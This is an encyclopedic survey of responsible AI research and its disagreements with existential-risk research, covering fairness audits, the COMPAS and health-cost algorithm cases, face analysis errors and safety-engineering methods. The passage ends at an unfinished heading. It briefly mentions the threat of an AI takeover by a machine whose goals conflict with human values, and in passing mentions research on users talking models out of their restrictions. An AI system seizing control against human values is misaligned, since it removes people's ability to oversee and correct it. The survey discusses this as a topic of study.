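# Responsible AI as a research field, and its disagreements with existential-risk research

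## What responsible AI covers and how it became a field

Responsible AI is the academic study of how artificial intelligence systems harm people, and of how designers, companies and governments can find, prevent and answer for that harm. Its researchers come from computer science, law, philosophy, sociology and engineering, and most study systems that are already in use or close to it. Researchers in a related field, existential-risk research, study whether AI could cause human extinction or permanently take the future out of human control. The two groups work on several of the same problems but disagree about which dangers are real, what causes them, and where money and regulation should go.

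Suppose an emergency department installs a program that uses each arriving patient's age, pulse, blood pressure and complaint to calculate an urgency score, which determines the order in which doctors see patients. A sociologist would ask how the hospital came to define urgency this way, whose treatment records were used to train the program, and what a patient can do about a low score. If staff used to record some patients' pain less often than others', the scores will reflect that habit. A safety engineer would start with the losses the hospital cannot accept, such as a patient with sepsis dying in the waiting room, and work back to the conditions that could lead to them. These might include a nurse having no time to override the score, a sensor failing without alerting anyone, or a flu season unlike any in the training data.

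An existential-risk researcher would probably have little interest in the triage tool itself and would ask about the technology it belongs to. The program optimises a measurable stand-in for what the hospital wants, and the stand-in may be wrong. Staff can notice a bad urgency score and switch the program off. This researcher studies whether people could still do that with a far more capable system that acts on its own and has a wrong objective. All of these can be good questions about the same software, but they require very different evidence, and the last requires evidence about systems that mostly do not exist yet.

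### The AI Index framework

The *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), defines responsible AI as the practices and governance mechanisms that aim to make AI systems safe, fair and beneficial, and to make them work as intended. It divides the subject into fourteen dimensions in three layers. The right-hand column below applies each layer to the hypothetical triage tool.

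| Layer | Dimensions | In the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Core function and behaviour: what a system should achieve | Validity and reliability; privacy; data stewardship; fairness and bias; transparency and auditability; explainability; autonomy and human agency; environmental sustainability; factuality and truthfulness | Error rates are similar across groups of patients, and a nurse can see which readings produced a score |
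| System integrity and risk controls: how people manage technical and operational risk | Security; safety; robustness | The department goes back to manual triage when a sensor fails |
| Governance, accountability and enforcement: who answers for the outcome | Accountability and liability; human oversight and contestability | A named person owns the tool, and a patient can ask a human to reassess the score |

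The list is a compilation, and nearly every entry refers back to policy documents, chiefly the European Union's ethics guidelines, the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, and the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This edition adds autonomy, environmental sustainability and human oversight. Improving one dimension can worsen another. Stanford HAI cites recent experiments in which training a model for better privacy made it less fair, or training it for safety made it less accurate, and reports that no framework exists for deciding such trade-offs. These decisions are difficult partly because several dimensions have meaning only in a particular setting. A fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may be useless in a clinic, where groups of patients differ in how often they have a disease.

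The framework has no separate entry for extinction or loss of control. The closest entries are human oversight, which includes the power to override a system's decisions, and safety, which is defined to include risks to people, the environment, political systems and human rights. A reader could place existential risk under either entry, or leave it out, without contradicting the framework.

### A term with several meanings

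Researchers draw the boundary of responsible AI in different places. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use the term for all technical and social efforts to develop and deploy AI safely, ethically and for society's benefit. This includes both "AI ethics" and "AI safety", so existential-risk researchers are also doing responsible AI, though by their count the great majority of papers on each side never engage with the other. They describe their usage as pragmatic and note that the disagreement between the camps increasingly shapes how governments and firms define the term. Choosing a definition is therefore a small part of the disagreement, since a funder or ministry with a "responsible AI" budget has to decide who may apply.

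Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, define responsible AI much more narrowly, as a property of a system. Under their definition, a responsible AI system ensures auditability and accountability during its design, development and use, according to its specifications and the regulation that applies in its domain. They distinguish this from "trustworthy AI", the broader European programme of legal, ethical and technical requirements such as robustness, privacy and non-discrimination. An auditor could check whether a system meets their definition, but in a domain without meaningful regulation, the auditor would have only the developer's own specifications to check against. *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (2026) adopts the definition for hydrology, while noting that no definition is yet universally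 accepted.

Other definitions focus on national governments or workplaces. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores national governments, centres on human rights, inclusion and the public good, and treats governments as both regulators and heavy users of AI. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) describes responsible AI as something people do inside institutions. Somebody raises a worry, colleagues judge whether it is significant, and the team then builds a response into the system or fails to. Its example is software for combating human trafficking. Trafficking is hard to observe and people dispute what counts as trafficking, so a developer who picks a measurable proxy for it makes both a factual and a moral judgement.

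One review incidentally shows how unclear the boundary is. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) looked for studies that turn responsible AI principles into working mechanisms in deployed systems. The reviewers read 455 studies from their database search in full and kept 29; many of the others treated responsible AI only as a concept. Although the reviewers had written down their criteria in advance, they disagreed a good deal about which studies to keep. Before they discussed the conflicts, their agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

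### Existential risk and the two senses of "safety"

In this debate, an existential risk from AI is a risk that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Existential-risk research aims to prevent either outcome, and many of the people who do it call it "AI safety". Häggström (2024), a mathematician whose own contributions are mostly to AI safety, compares it with AI ethics in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He describes AI safety as the study of what happens once AI rivals humanity for control, including how to avoid a takeover by a machine whose goals conflict with human values. AI ethics, in his account, deals with issues in present-day technology, such as bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. He says the two fields differ mostly in emphasis and warns that the boundaries between them are loose.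 Outsiders have trouble seeing the difference. Häggström recalls a November 2022 talk in which Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing expert who had just joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety, admitted that a few months earlier he had thought the two names were near-synonyms.

Engineers had long used the word "safety" in a different sense. In aviation, rail or medicine, safety is freedom from unacceptable harm in a stated use, and the harm can be one injured passenger. Stanford HAI follows this older sense. Under its safety dimension, it asks developers to specify a system's normal behaviour, analyse what happens outside those bounds, and plan how to detect and repair the damage. Its example is an industrial control system that falls back to manual operation when readings go wrong. This older sense is also hard to apply to AI. Nirujan and colleagues note that established standards such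 as EN 50126-1, for railways, and IEC 62443, for the security of industrial control systems, rest largely on the assumptions that a system behaves the same way every time and that engineers can list the tests in advance. A learned model can get worse after installation because the patients or passengers have changed, while the usual readings of processor load and memory stay normal.

So the triage tool could be unsafe in the engineer's sense on its first day, by sending one patient to the back of the queue, without posing any safety problem in the sense Häggström describes. People often conflate the two senses when they argue publicly about whether a company "takes safety seriously".

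### From principles to audits

The idea that designers put values into technology is older than the field of responsible AI. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* draws on work in the sociology of technology and the study of design by Madeleine Akrich (1992), Lucy Suchman (2007) and Katie Shilton (2013). Scholars in this tradition observed how people raise and negotiate values through ordinary technical choices and the way an organisation arranges its work. Hardly any of this work concerned machine learning, but it gave later researchers the method of observing what developers do.

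The field's two main conferences both started in 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). ACM and AAAI are the professional societies for computing and for AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count 942 papers published at FAccT and 833 at AIES by July 2025. Most technology companies also began to engage actively with the subject in 2018, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). In 2019 the OECD's member states and a few partners adopted its AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

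Many other bodies published statements of principle in these years, which supplied the vocabulary that the AI Index still uses. These statements gave engineers little guidance on what to build. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* credits the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt with arguing in 2019 that such principles acquire practical meaning only through the norms of a particular context. For example, a hospital cannot apply the principle "be fair" until somebody decides whether fairness means equal waiting times or equal death rates.

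Laws then began to set specific requirements. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk and requires those in its high-risk class to have risk management, logging, documentation and human oversight. In a review of 44 studies, Nirujan and colleagues trace a corresponding shift in the research, mostly after 2023, from abstract principles to engineering tools such as monitors that detect when incoming data has drifted from the training data, records of where a dataset came from, and audit logs. In the most ambitious approach, engineers write a legal or ethical requirement as a machine-readable rule, software checks each new version of a model against it, and versions that fail are not released to users. There is little evidence so far that this works. Many of the studies propose an architecture or a prototype, and fewer test one in a realistic setting over time.

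The field has also not fully integrated its social and technical work. *Responsible AI* (2026) criticises technical researchers for building refined fairness measures while ignoring how organisations work, and governance scholars for proposing committees and procedures without thinking hard enough about the conflicts those committees will face.

### How large the field is

The best available count of responsible AI papers comes from Stanford HAI, which searched for responsible AI keywords in papers accepted by only six conferences: FAccT, AIES, and four general AI conferences (AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS). It found 1,521 papers in 2025, up 19% from 1,278 in 2024 and more than four times the 329 in 2019. Security and safety was the largest topic with 641 papers, followed by fairness and bias with 462, transparency and explainability with 405, and privacy and data governance with 248. These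 add up to more than the total because a paper can fall under several topics.

Much of the growth reflects the growth of AI research in general. Responsible AI makes up about 8% of accepted papers at the four general conferences, a share that has stayed flat since 2019 apart from a spike at AAAI in 2024. The count also leaves out much of the work by sociologists and lawyers, who publish largely in journals and books, and by safety engineers, who have their own conferences. The keywords match only 67% of the papers at FAccT and 55% at AIES, which are the field's own conferences. The search is probably too strict, though it is possible that many of the unmatched papers lie outside the field.

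The biggest category, "security and safety", has the opposite problem. The AI Index does not divide its 641 papers by motive, and a paper on how to stop users from talking a model out of its restrictions could come from someone worried about fraud or someone worried about extinction. The total therefore doesn't measure the size of either camp. The national figures also need care. China's count rose from 322 papers to 812 in a single year, while the United States' count fell from 788 to 394. Such an abrupt swing could come from a change in how the papers were collected, which should be ruled out before looking for other explanations.

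### Company departments and the people who study them

"Responsible AI" is also a job title at large companies, for people who test products for unequal error rates, write documentation and advise on policy. Researchers in the field study these employees as well as AI systems and their effects.

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 such studies, published up to August 2025. The early ones describe lone advocates inside companies, who tested for bias on their own initiative or after a scandal. In one, the organisation had told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of searching for harmful bias. Studies since 2023 report dedicated posts, established procedures for fairness testing, and documentation that counts towards some employees' performance targets, but also too little training and uneven support from management. Most of this evidence comes from interviews with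 employees, which 106 of the studies used. Two ran controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. The review is decent evidence that the work has become a profession, but much weaker evidence on whether the products now do less harm. Company departments and the research field also overlap, since five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research and about a fifth of the papers they reviewed have authors in industry.

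Surveys of management give similar results and also rely on self-report. In a poll by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, which had no respondents from China, the share of organisations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Organisations most often gave primary responsibility for AI governance to information security (21%), while 17% gave it to a dedicated AI governance role. The average maturity score was 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means that a company is still integrating its practices and 3 means that all the necessary ones are in place.

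AI developers use the field's vocabulary sparingly. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) compared the websites, technical documents and chatbot answers of four developers. It found that Google and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI discussed responsible AI on their websites, but their technical documents used its terms only occasionally. All four companies wrote about safety a good deal, though readers cannot tell from a word count which sense of the word the companies meant.

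Companies' concerns about AI also differ from the topics the field studies. In the McKinsey poll, 74% of organisations considered inaccuracy a relevant risk and 72% cybersecurity. Equity and fairness was the second-largest topic in the conference count, but only 30% of organisations considered it a relevant risk, down from 34% the year before, and 22% said they were addressing it.

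## The sociological strand: harm as a product of institutions

Many of the sociologists, lawyers and computer scientists who study responsible AI hold that AI systems reproduce the priorities and inequalities of the institutions that build and use them. A system that learns from data needs past records and something to predict, and an institution supplies both. Developers often use billing and arrest records because hospitals and police forces keep them carefully, even when their customers want to know about illness and crime. People in the institution then decide how to use the output. A court can use the same risk score to keep a defendant in jail or to offer him extra support. If this view is right, researchers who examine only the model will miss much of what causes the harm, and repairing the model may not remove it.

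Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) go further in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, arguing that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, so calling an algorithm fair by itself is a category error. They work in the field they criticise, and they want designers to treat the model as one part of a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that determine what it does in use.

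### The five abstraction traps

Computer science students learn abstraction, which means describing a program by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps," or ways this habit misleads people who try to build fair software. Their main example is pretrial risk assessment, in which software estimates for a judge how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released.

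A developer falls into the framing trap by analysing too little of the system. Suppose the developer of a tool that scores defendants guarantees that racial disparity will stay below some percentage if the court uses the tool's thresholds. The guarantee covers only the score, but what matters to the defendant is whether the judge orders release, bail or detention. Judges follow such recommendations inconsistently, and if a judge overrides the tool mostly in favour of white defendants, the guarantee fails without any change to the software.

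Programmers also value reusable code, which leads to the portability trap. The same classifier can sort job applicants, borrowers or defendants, but fairness requires different things in each case. Selbst and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for metered electricity. A tool designed for one court may not suit another, even in the same country.

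The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for the whole of a social concept. US employment regulators use an 80% rule, which treats a hiring test as suspect if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of another's. Researchers have turned this rule into a mathematical measure of bias, but it covers only the first step of the legal argument. The employer can then argue that the test is related to the job, and the applicant can point to an equally effective, less discriminatory test that the employer refused to use.

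People change their behaviour when a new tool arrives, and a designer who ignores this falls into the ripple effect trap. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that when two otherwise identical hospitals installed CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over who had authority to run them and interpret the results. A risk questionnaire that asks how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested gives the defendant a reason to lie. Risk scores can also change what a court values. Judges sentence people for at least seven recognised reasons, including deterrence, retribution and rehabilitation, and a score that measures only dangerousness may lead them to neglect the other reasons.

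The last is the solutionism trap, in which nobody asks whether the answer should involve software. A county that wants to jail fewer people before trial could commission a risk tool or release people charged with non-violent crimes by default, but a team that begins with the tool never compares the two options.

Selbst and colleagues support their account of the traps with examples and older research on technology. They do not measure how often projects fall into each trap or how much harm results. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies this framework of traps to several branches of AI research, including AI safety, which it criticises for treating ripple effects in a narrowly formal way. *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, extends the wider argument to advanced AI and calls the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate.

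### Why fairness measures conflict

The formalism trap has a mathematical counterpart. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, since similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend.

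Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, and that the first followed from the second. Her analysis uses four quantities:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
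- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the tool correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag it produces (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the N(1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, FPR must also differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a reoffender. In the hypothetical example below, the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both groups.

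| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Reoffend | 600 (50%) | 360 (30%) |
| Reoffenders flagged (65%) | 390 | 234 |
| All people flagged | 650 | 390 |
| Flagged wrongly | 260 | 156 |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

A flag is equally predictive in both groups, since 60% of flagged people in each reoffend. But among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. If the developer required a false positive rate of 19% in both groups while keeping 60% of flags correct, the tool would have to miss 72% of reoffenders in group A and 35% in group B.

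Chouldechova had data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS scored in 2013 and 2014. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. She found large gaps even at a stricter cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics had said counted too many people as high risk. She also calculated how such a gap could affect sentences. If a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence, non-reoffenders in group A of the example above serve about three months more on average than those in group B.

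Mathematics can show which combinations of criteria are possible, but people have to choose among them. Requiring equal predictive value gives judges a label that means the same for everyone, while requiring equal false positive rates gives people who would not reoffend the same risk of unnecessary detention in either group. The choice depends on who should bear the harm from mistakes, and people with different interests and values will disagree about that. Selbst and colleagues compare a court with a CV screen. If the screen wrongly passes an applicant, the employer wastes an interview, while a wrong rejection ends the applicant's chances. In a court, a wrong high-risk label can keep someone locked up. Somebody also has to decide how many wrong detentions are worth one prevented crime. Chouldechova cites estimates that put the cost of missing a reoffender at anywhere from 2.6 to more than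 15 times the cost of a wrong flag.

Decisions about fairness are political even when an engineer makes them by accepting a default setting. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) criticises researchers who present fairness as a trade-off that mathematics can solve, because this gives their choice unearned technical authority.

The base rate measures recorded reoffending, which depends partly on where police patrol and whom they stop. More policing of one neighbourhood can raise its recorded rate even if people there behave no differently. The equation works with any base rate the analyst enters, so it can't be used to tell whether a difference between groups is real. An institution can also change how much harm a wrong flag does. US federal courts use a different score to plan support for people after conviction, and a false positive there may give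 someone help they didn't need. The false positive rates would still differ between groups, but the injustice would be much smaller.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

The best evidence that an institution's records can produce discrimination comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments, and use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest, as used at an academic hospital. Its main sample contained 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, followed for varying periods between 2013 and 2015.

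Outside researchers can usually measure a disparity in a commercial system but have to guess at its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, and could link them to diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the programme. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

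The developers had trained the software to predict health care costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. That is broadly true, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients in the sample had about 58% more active chronic illnesses, yet their care cost only about 12% more. They made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits, as would be expected if they had trouble getting routine care. The algorithm predicted cost about as well for both groups, so testing how accurately it did so would have revealed little wrong.

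Researchers still disagree about how to describe the error. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes it as a mismatch between need and its proxy, and argues that the proxy would have passed a conventional validity test. Others call it label bias, because the label the model learned to predict was a distorted record of what the hospital wanted. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a more direct measure of medical need can make the selection more accurate and more equitable. The supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy therefore came partly from measuring accuracy against the wrong target.

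This case partly supports the sociological position. The discrimination came from unequal access to care, which inspecting the code alone would not have revealed. But the remedy was to train the software on a different target, which developers can do without reforming the hospital. Black patients would get a fairer share of places on the programme but might still struggle to get an ordinary appointment.

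### Gender Shades and face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) studied the face analysis industry's choice of test data. Companies and governments judge the software on standard collections of photographs. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection, which a US government agency had released with the aim of geographical diversity, and 86.2% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru then built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types on a six-point medical scale. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through three commercial products that guess whether a face is male or female. The products had the following error rates:

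| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the first column might have thought any of these products was ready for sale. The African portraits tended to have lower resolution than the European ones, so the two researchers repeated the analysis on the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included many lighter and darker faces. They found the same pattern. They couldn't show that unbalanced training data caused the errors, because none of the companies described its training data. They also suggested that face shape or ways of presenting gender, which may vary with skin colour, could account for some of the gap.

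These figures measure the accuracy of products from 2017, not current ones. Later disputes were about how people use face recognition. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software, at its default setting, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 of them, disproportionately people of colour. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence before accepting a match. But its own marketing had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police customer did not know that it should change the setting. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of the face recognition searches they ran in one year. *Gender Shades* tested software on clear portraits of politicians, so a vendor could remove every gap in its table and still know little about how often a police force will accuse the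 wrong person.

### Values in language models

More recent work applies the sociological argument to language models, which have no single decision for an auditor to count. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), argues that the people who write benchmarks build their own values into the scores, and that a single number hides disagreement between societies. During an internship at Google Research, she developed a test based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family and politics. The test compares the spread of a model's likely answers with the spread of answers in each country, without treating any country's answers as correct. When she tested Google's PaLM on whether respondents would object to homosexual neighbours, its answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands.

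Johnson also found that another Google model, LaMDA, gave different answers about the importance of family when she replaced "not important" with "unimportant". Her test averages over several wordings for this reason, but this sensitivity makes it hard to say that a model has stable values. Both models date from 2022, so the findings are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about current products. They also cover only a model's answers in a test, so researchers would need other methods to find out whether those answers harm anyone.

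### How researchers study institutions

Obermeyer and colleagues had inside access for their audit, while Buolamwini and Gebru worked from outside. Outside audits need no cooperation from the company and are easy to repeat, but they rarely show what causes a disparity. Courts can sometimes force a company or agency to open its records. In 2011 Idaho introduced a formula to set limits on assistance for people with developmental disabilities. When some of them reported drastic cuts, the state refused to explain the calculation, calling it a trade secret. The ACLU brought a class action, obtained the formula, and learned that its designers had thrown out two-thirds of their historical records because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense.

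In ethnography, a researcher spends weeks or months in a workplace, watching what people do and asking them why. Barley's study of CT scanners is one example. An ethnographer can learn that nurses ignore an alarm, or that a judge looks at the score only after making up her mind, which nobody could learn from the software's logs alone. But each study covers few sites, so findings from two hospitals may not apply to others.

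Participatory design lets the people a system will affect help decide what it should do. Selbst and colleagues recommend working with advocacy groups and directly with the affected populations, and suggest giving defence lawyers a formal way to challenge a risk score in front of the judge. The main difficulty, they write, is that researchers tend to consult groups they already know or that already have a public voice, and so become "accidental kingmakers" who choose whose idea of fairness will count.

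Labour and supply-chain studies trace the human work behind a product, from labelling data to correcting the product's mistakes. ScaleFactor, an American start-up, claimed to have AI that could replace accountants for small businesses. Former employees told reporters that dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand, in Austin or at a contractor's office in the Philippines. Some customers received books full of errors and had to hire accountants again. A researcher who tested ScaleFactor's product without asking about its staff would largely have been testing the accountants' work.

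### Systems that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use ScaleFactor as one of their cases in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, whose argument is partly separate from the fairness debate. They claim that many deployed AI systems fail at their task, and that critics as well as vendors tend to assume they succeed. They want regulators to ask whether a system does anything useful before asking whether it serves good values. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

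Raji and colleagues began with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies that journalists had helped to compile. They selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology sold as AI or as data-driven had failed and caused harm, and then grouped the failures by cause:

- Some tasks are impossible, such as inferring criminality from a person's face, because nothing in the data could reveal the answer.
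- Some systems have engineering faults, such as Idaho's corrupt records, or a smoke alarm that its owner could switch off by accident with a wave of the hand.
- Others fail after release, when conditions change, an attacker interferes, or people use them in unplanned ways.
- In the remaining cases a seller misrepresents what the product can do.

One of their cases shows how an institution can turn a doubtful result into a serious harm. After the BBC exposed cheating on English tests that foreign students took for British visas, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results and had no way to protect people who were wrongly accused, but it began cancelling the visas of people whose tests ETS had classified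 as invalid. Experts later disagreed about whether the error rate was closer to 1% or 30%. About 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, though only some of them by disproving the accusation.

Raji and colleagues also criticise fairness research. Audits of hiring software often check whether it meets the 80% rule, but rarely whether its scores predict good work. A program that chose applicants at random could pass such an audit. Testing is better established in medicine, yet a tool for predicting sepsis still reached hundreds of American hospitals before outside researchers evaluated it. They found that its risk estimates transferred poorly to new hospitals and that it discriminated against under-represented groups.

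Raji and colleagues extend the argument to existential risk. They call fears of losing control over a highly intelligent system extremely premature, because those fears depend on the industry being able to get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective. This is the weakest part of their case. They selected incidents because something had failed, so the incidents can show that failures are varied and serious, but not what share of systems fail. The collection also ends in 2021, and repeated failure at predicting fraud is weak evidence about whether later systems will be able to write software or plan an attack. A judgement that such fears are premature has to be revised as the technology improves.

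Their practical point has held up better. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the classification of failures and applied it to general-purpose AI. It warns that people may rely too heavily on a product because they misunderstand what it can do, and that tests before release may miss some faults that appear only in real use.

### Whether developers can use the advice

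An engineer could reasonably object that the advice to consider the social context is too general to build with, because it doesn't specify which parts to consider or when to stop. A developer of a court tool could spend years studying judges, probation officers, local elections and poverty without writing any code. Selbst and colleagues concede that nobody can design for every social contingency. In health care, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that there are checklists for identifying possible bias but no agreed quantitative method for routinely testing whether deployed models make health disparities worse.

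Selbst and colleagues reply that designers can begin with a modest extension. They suggest analysing at least one social element along with the technical ones, for example the model together with the way judges respond to its scores. A court could run a pilot to find out whether judges follow the recommendations before it adopts the tool everywhere. They also turn the traps into questions, in reverse order:

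1. Is a technical solution appropriate here at all?
2. Will it change the setting in a predictable way, so that the original problem stays the same?
3. Can it accommodate what people in this setting mean by fairness, including their right to contest it?
4. Do its assumptions match the place where people will use it?
5. Does the analysis include the people as well as the data?

A team may stop at any point, and if it goes ahead it should publish its answers as limitations of the work.

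These questions are more practical than a general appeal to context, but several have no clear standard for a satisfactory answer. Two competent teams could disagree about whether a tool's effects are predictable, and a company that wants to sell the tool will probably conclude that they are. The advice works best where somebody has already found a specific mechanism. After the study of health costs, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* could include a direct question about whether the prediction target is a good proxy for patients' needs. Researchers have begun to automate part of this check. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compares possible targets and picks the least biased, using records from only 1,024 patients in the health cost case. The test used existing data, and a hospital would still have to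 think of the better target before the method could compare it with the others.

The more specific the advice becomes, the more it resembles the technical fixes that sociologists distrust. Selbst and colleagues warn that developers may treat a system as fair once it contains a mathematical model of fairness, and so stop debating fairness even though the problem remains. A completed checklist could have the same effect. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares software engineering with the human sciences, finds this weakness in engineering research, where formal definitions reduce fairness to a property that a developer can verify. It argues that methods based on these definitions fail to produce systems free from discrimination even within their own technical scope. It also reports that some humanities scholars want developers to refuse to build certain systems.

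Refusal is a clear instruction, but it has drawbacks. Without a risk tool, a judge still decides who stays in jail, relying on her own impressions and a probation officer's recommendation, and both can be biased. Selbst and colleagues therefore ask researchers to compare a proposed tool with the existing human process and with policies that would make the tool unnecessary. In some counties, the tool might do better than the judge but worse than releasing most defendants by default.

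## The safety-engineering strand: hazards, safety cases and the limits of testing

Safety engineers also refuse to judge a model by itself, though they came to this view by investigating crashes and explosions. They treat safety as a property of a whole system in a stated use. Braking software that is safe with an attentive driver may be unsafe when the driver has stopped watching the road. They also hold that anyone who wants to run a dangerous system should first have to argue that it is safe enough. They want to do most of their work before a system harms anyone, whereas sociologists often begin after an institution has done so.

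### Looking for parts that break

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list everything a part is supposed to do and every way it could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its frequency and the difficulty of detecting it, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. A slow puncture in a car tyre might score 4, 6 and 3, for a total of 72, while a blowout at speed might score 10, 1 and 5, for a total of 50. Engineers would then give the puncture higher priority, although the blowout is far more likely to kill somebody.

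In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Suppose a self-driving test car hits a pedestrian only if both the software and the human operator fail to brake. If the software fails in one encounter in 1,000 and the operator in one in 100, multiplying the two rates gives one collision in 100,000 encounters. This assumes that the failures are independent. But people pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails, a tendency called automation complacency. If the operator is looking away in a third of the encounters where the software fails, the true figure is one in 3,000. An engineer could include this dependence in the tree, but she would have to think of it first, and it can arise without any part breaking.

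Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, proposed in the early 2000s that engineers treat safety as a control problem. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies seven lessons from her work to AI. One is that a system can be highly reliable and still unsafe. According to Leveson, nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the two decades before her 2012 book happened because the software met requirements that were wrong or incomplete, not because of coding errors.

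In Leveson's account, a controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, keeps a process within safe limits. The controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, feedback about it, and a model of how it behaves. Accidents often happen when that model no longer matches reality. A nurse who believes the triage tool checks for sepsis, when it does not, has a wrong model even if every part of the tool works to specification. Leveson also adopts a finding by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen that organisations tend to drift towards higher risk and let precautions decay, especially under pressure to cut costs.

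### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the procedure that Leveson and her colleague John Thomas built on this account. Analysts take four steps:

1. They name the losses that the people with a stake in the system will not accept, and the hazards that could lead to those losses.
2. They draw the control structure, which records who or what can direct each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
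3. They take each control action and ask how it could become unsafe.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which are the reasons why somebody or something might act unsafely.

The results become requirements for design, training and management. In this method, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. The definition separates what designers can control from what they can't. The makers of a self-driving car can't stop people from crossing roads in the dark, but they can stop the car from travelling fast while nobody is ready to brake.

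### The death in Tempe

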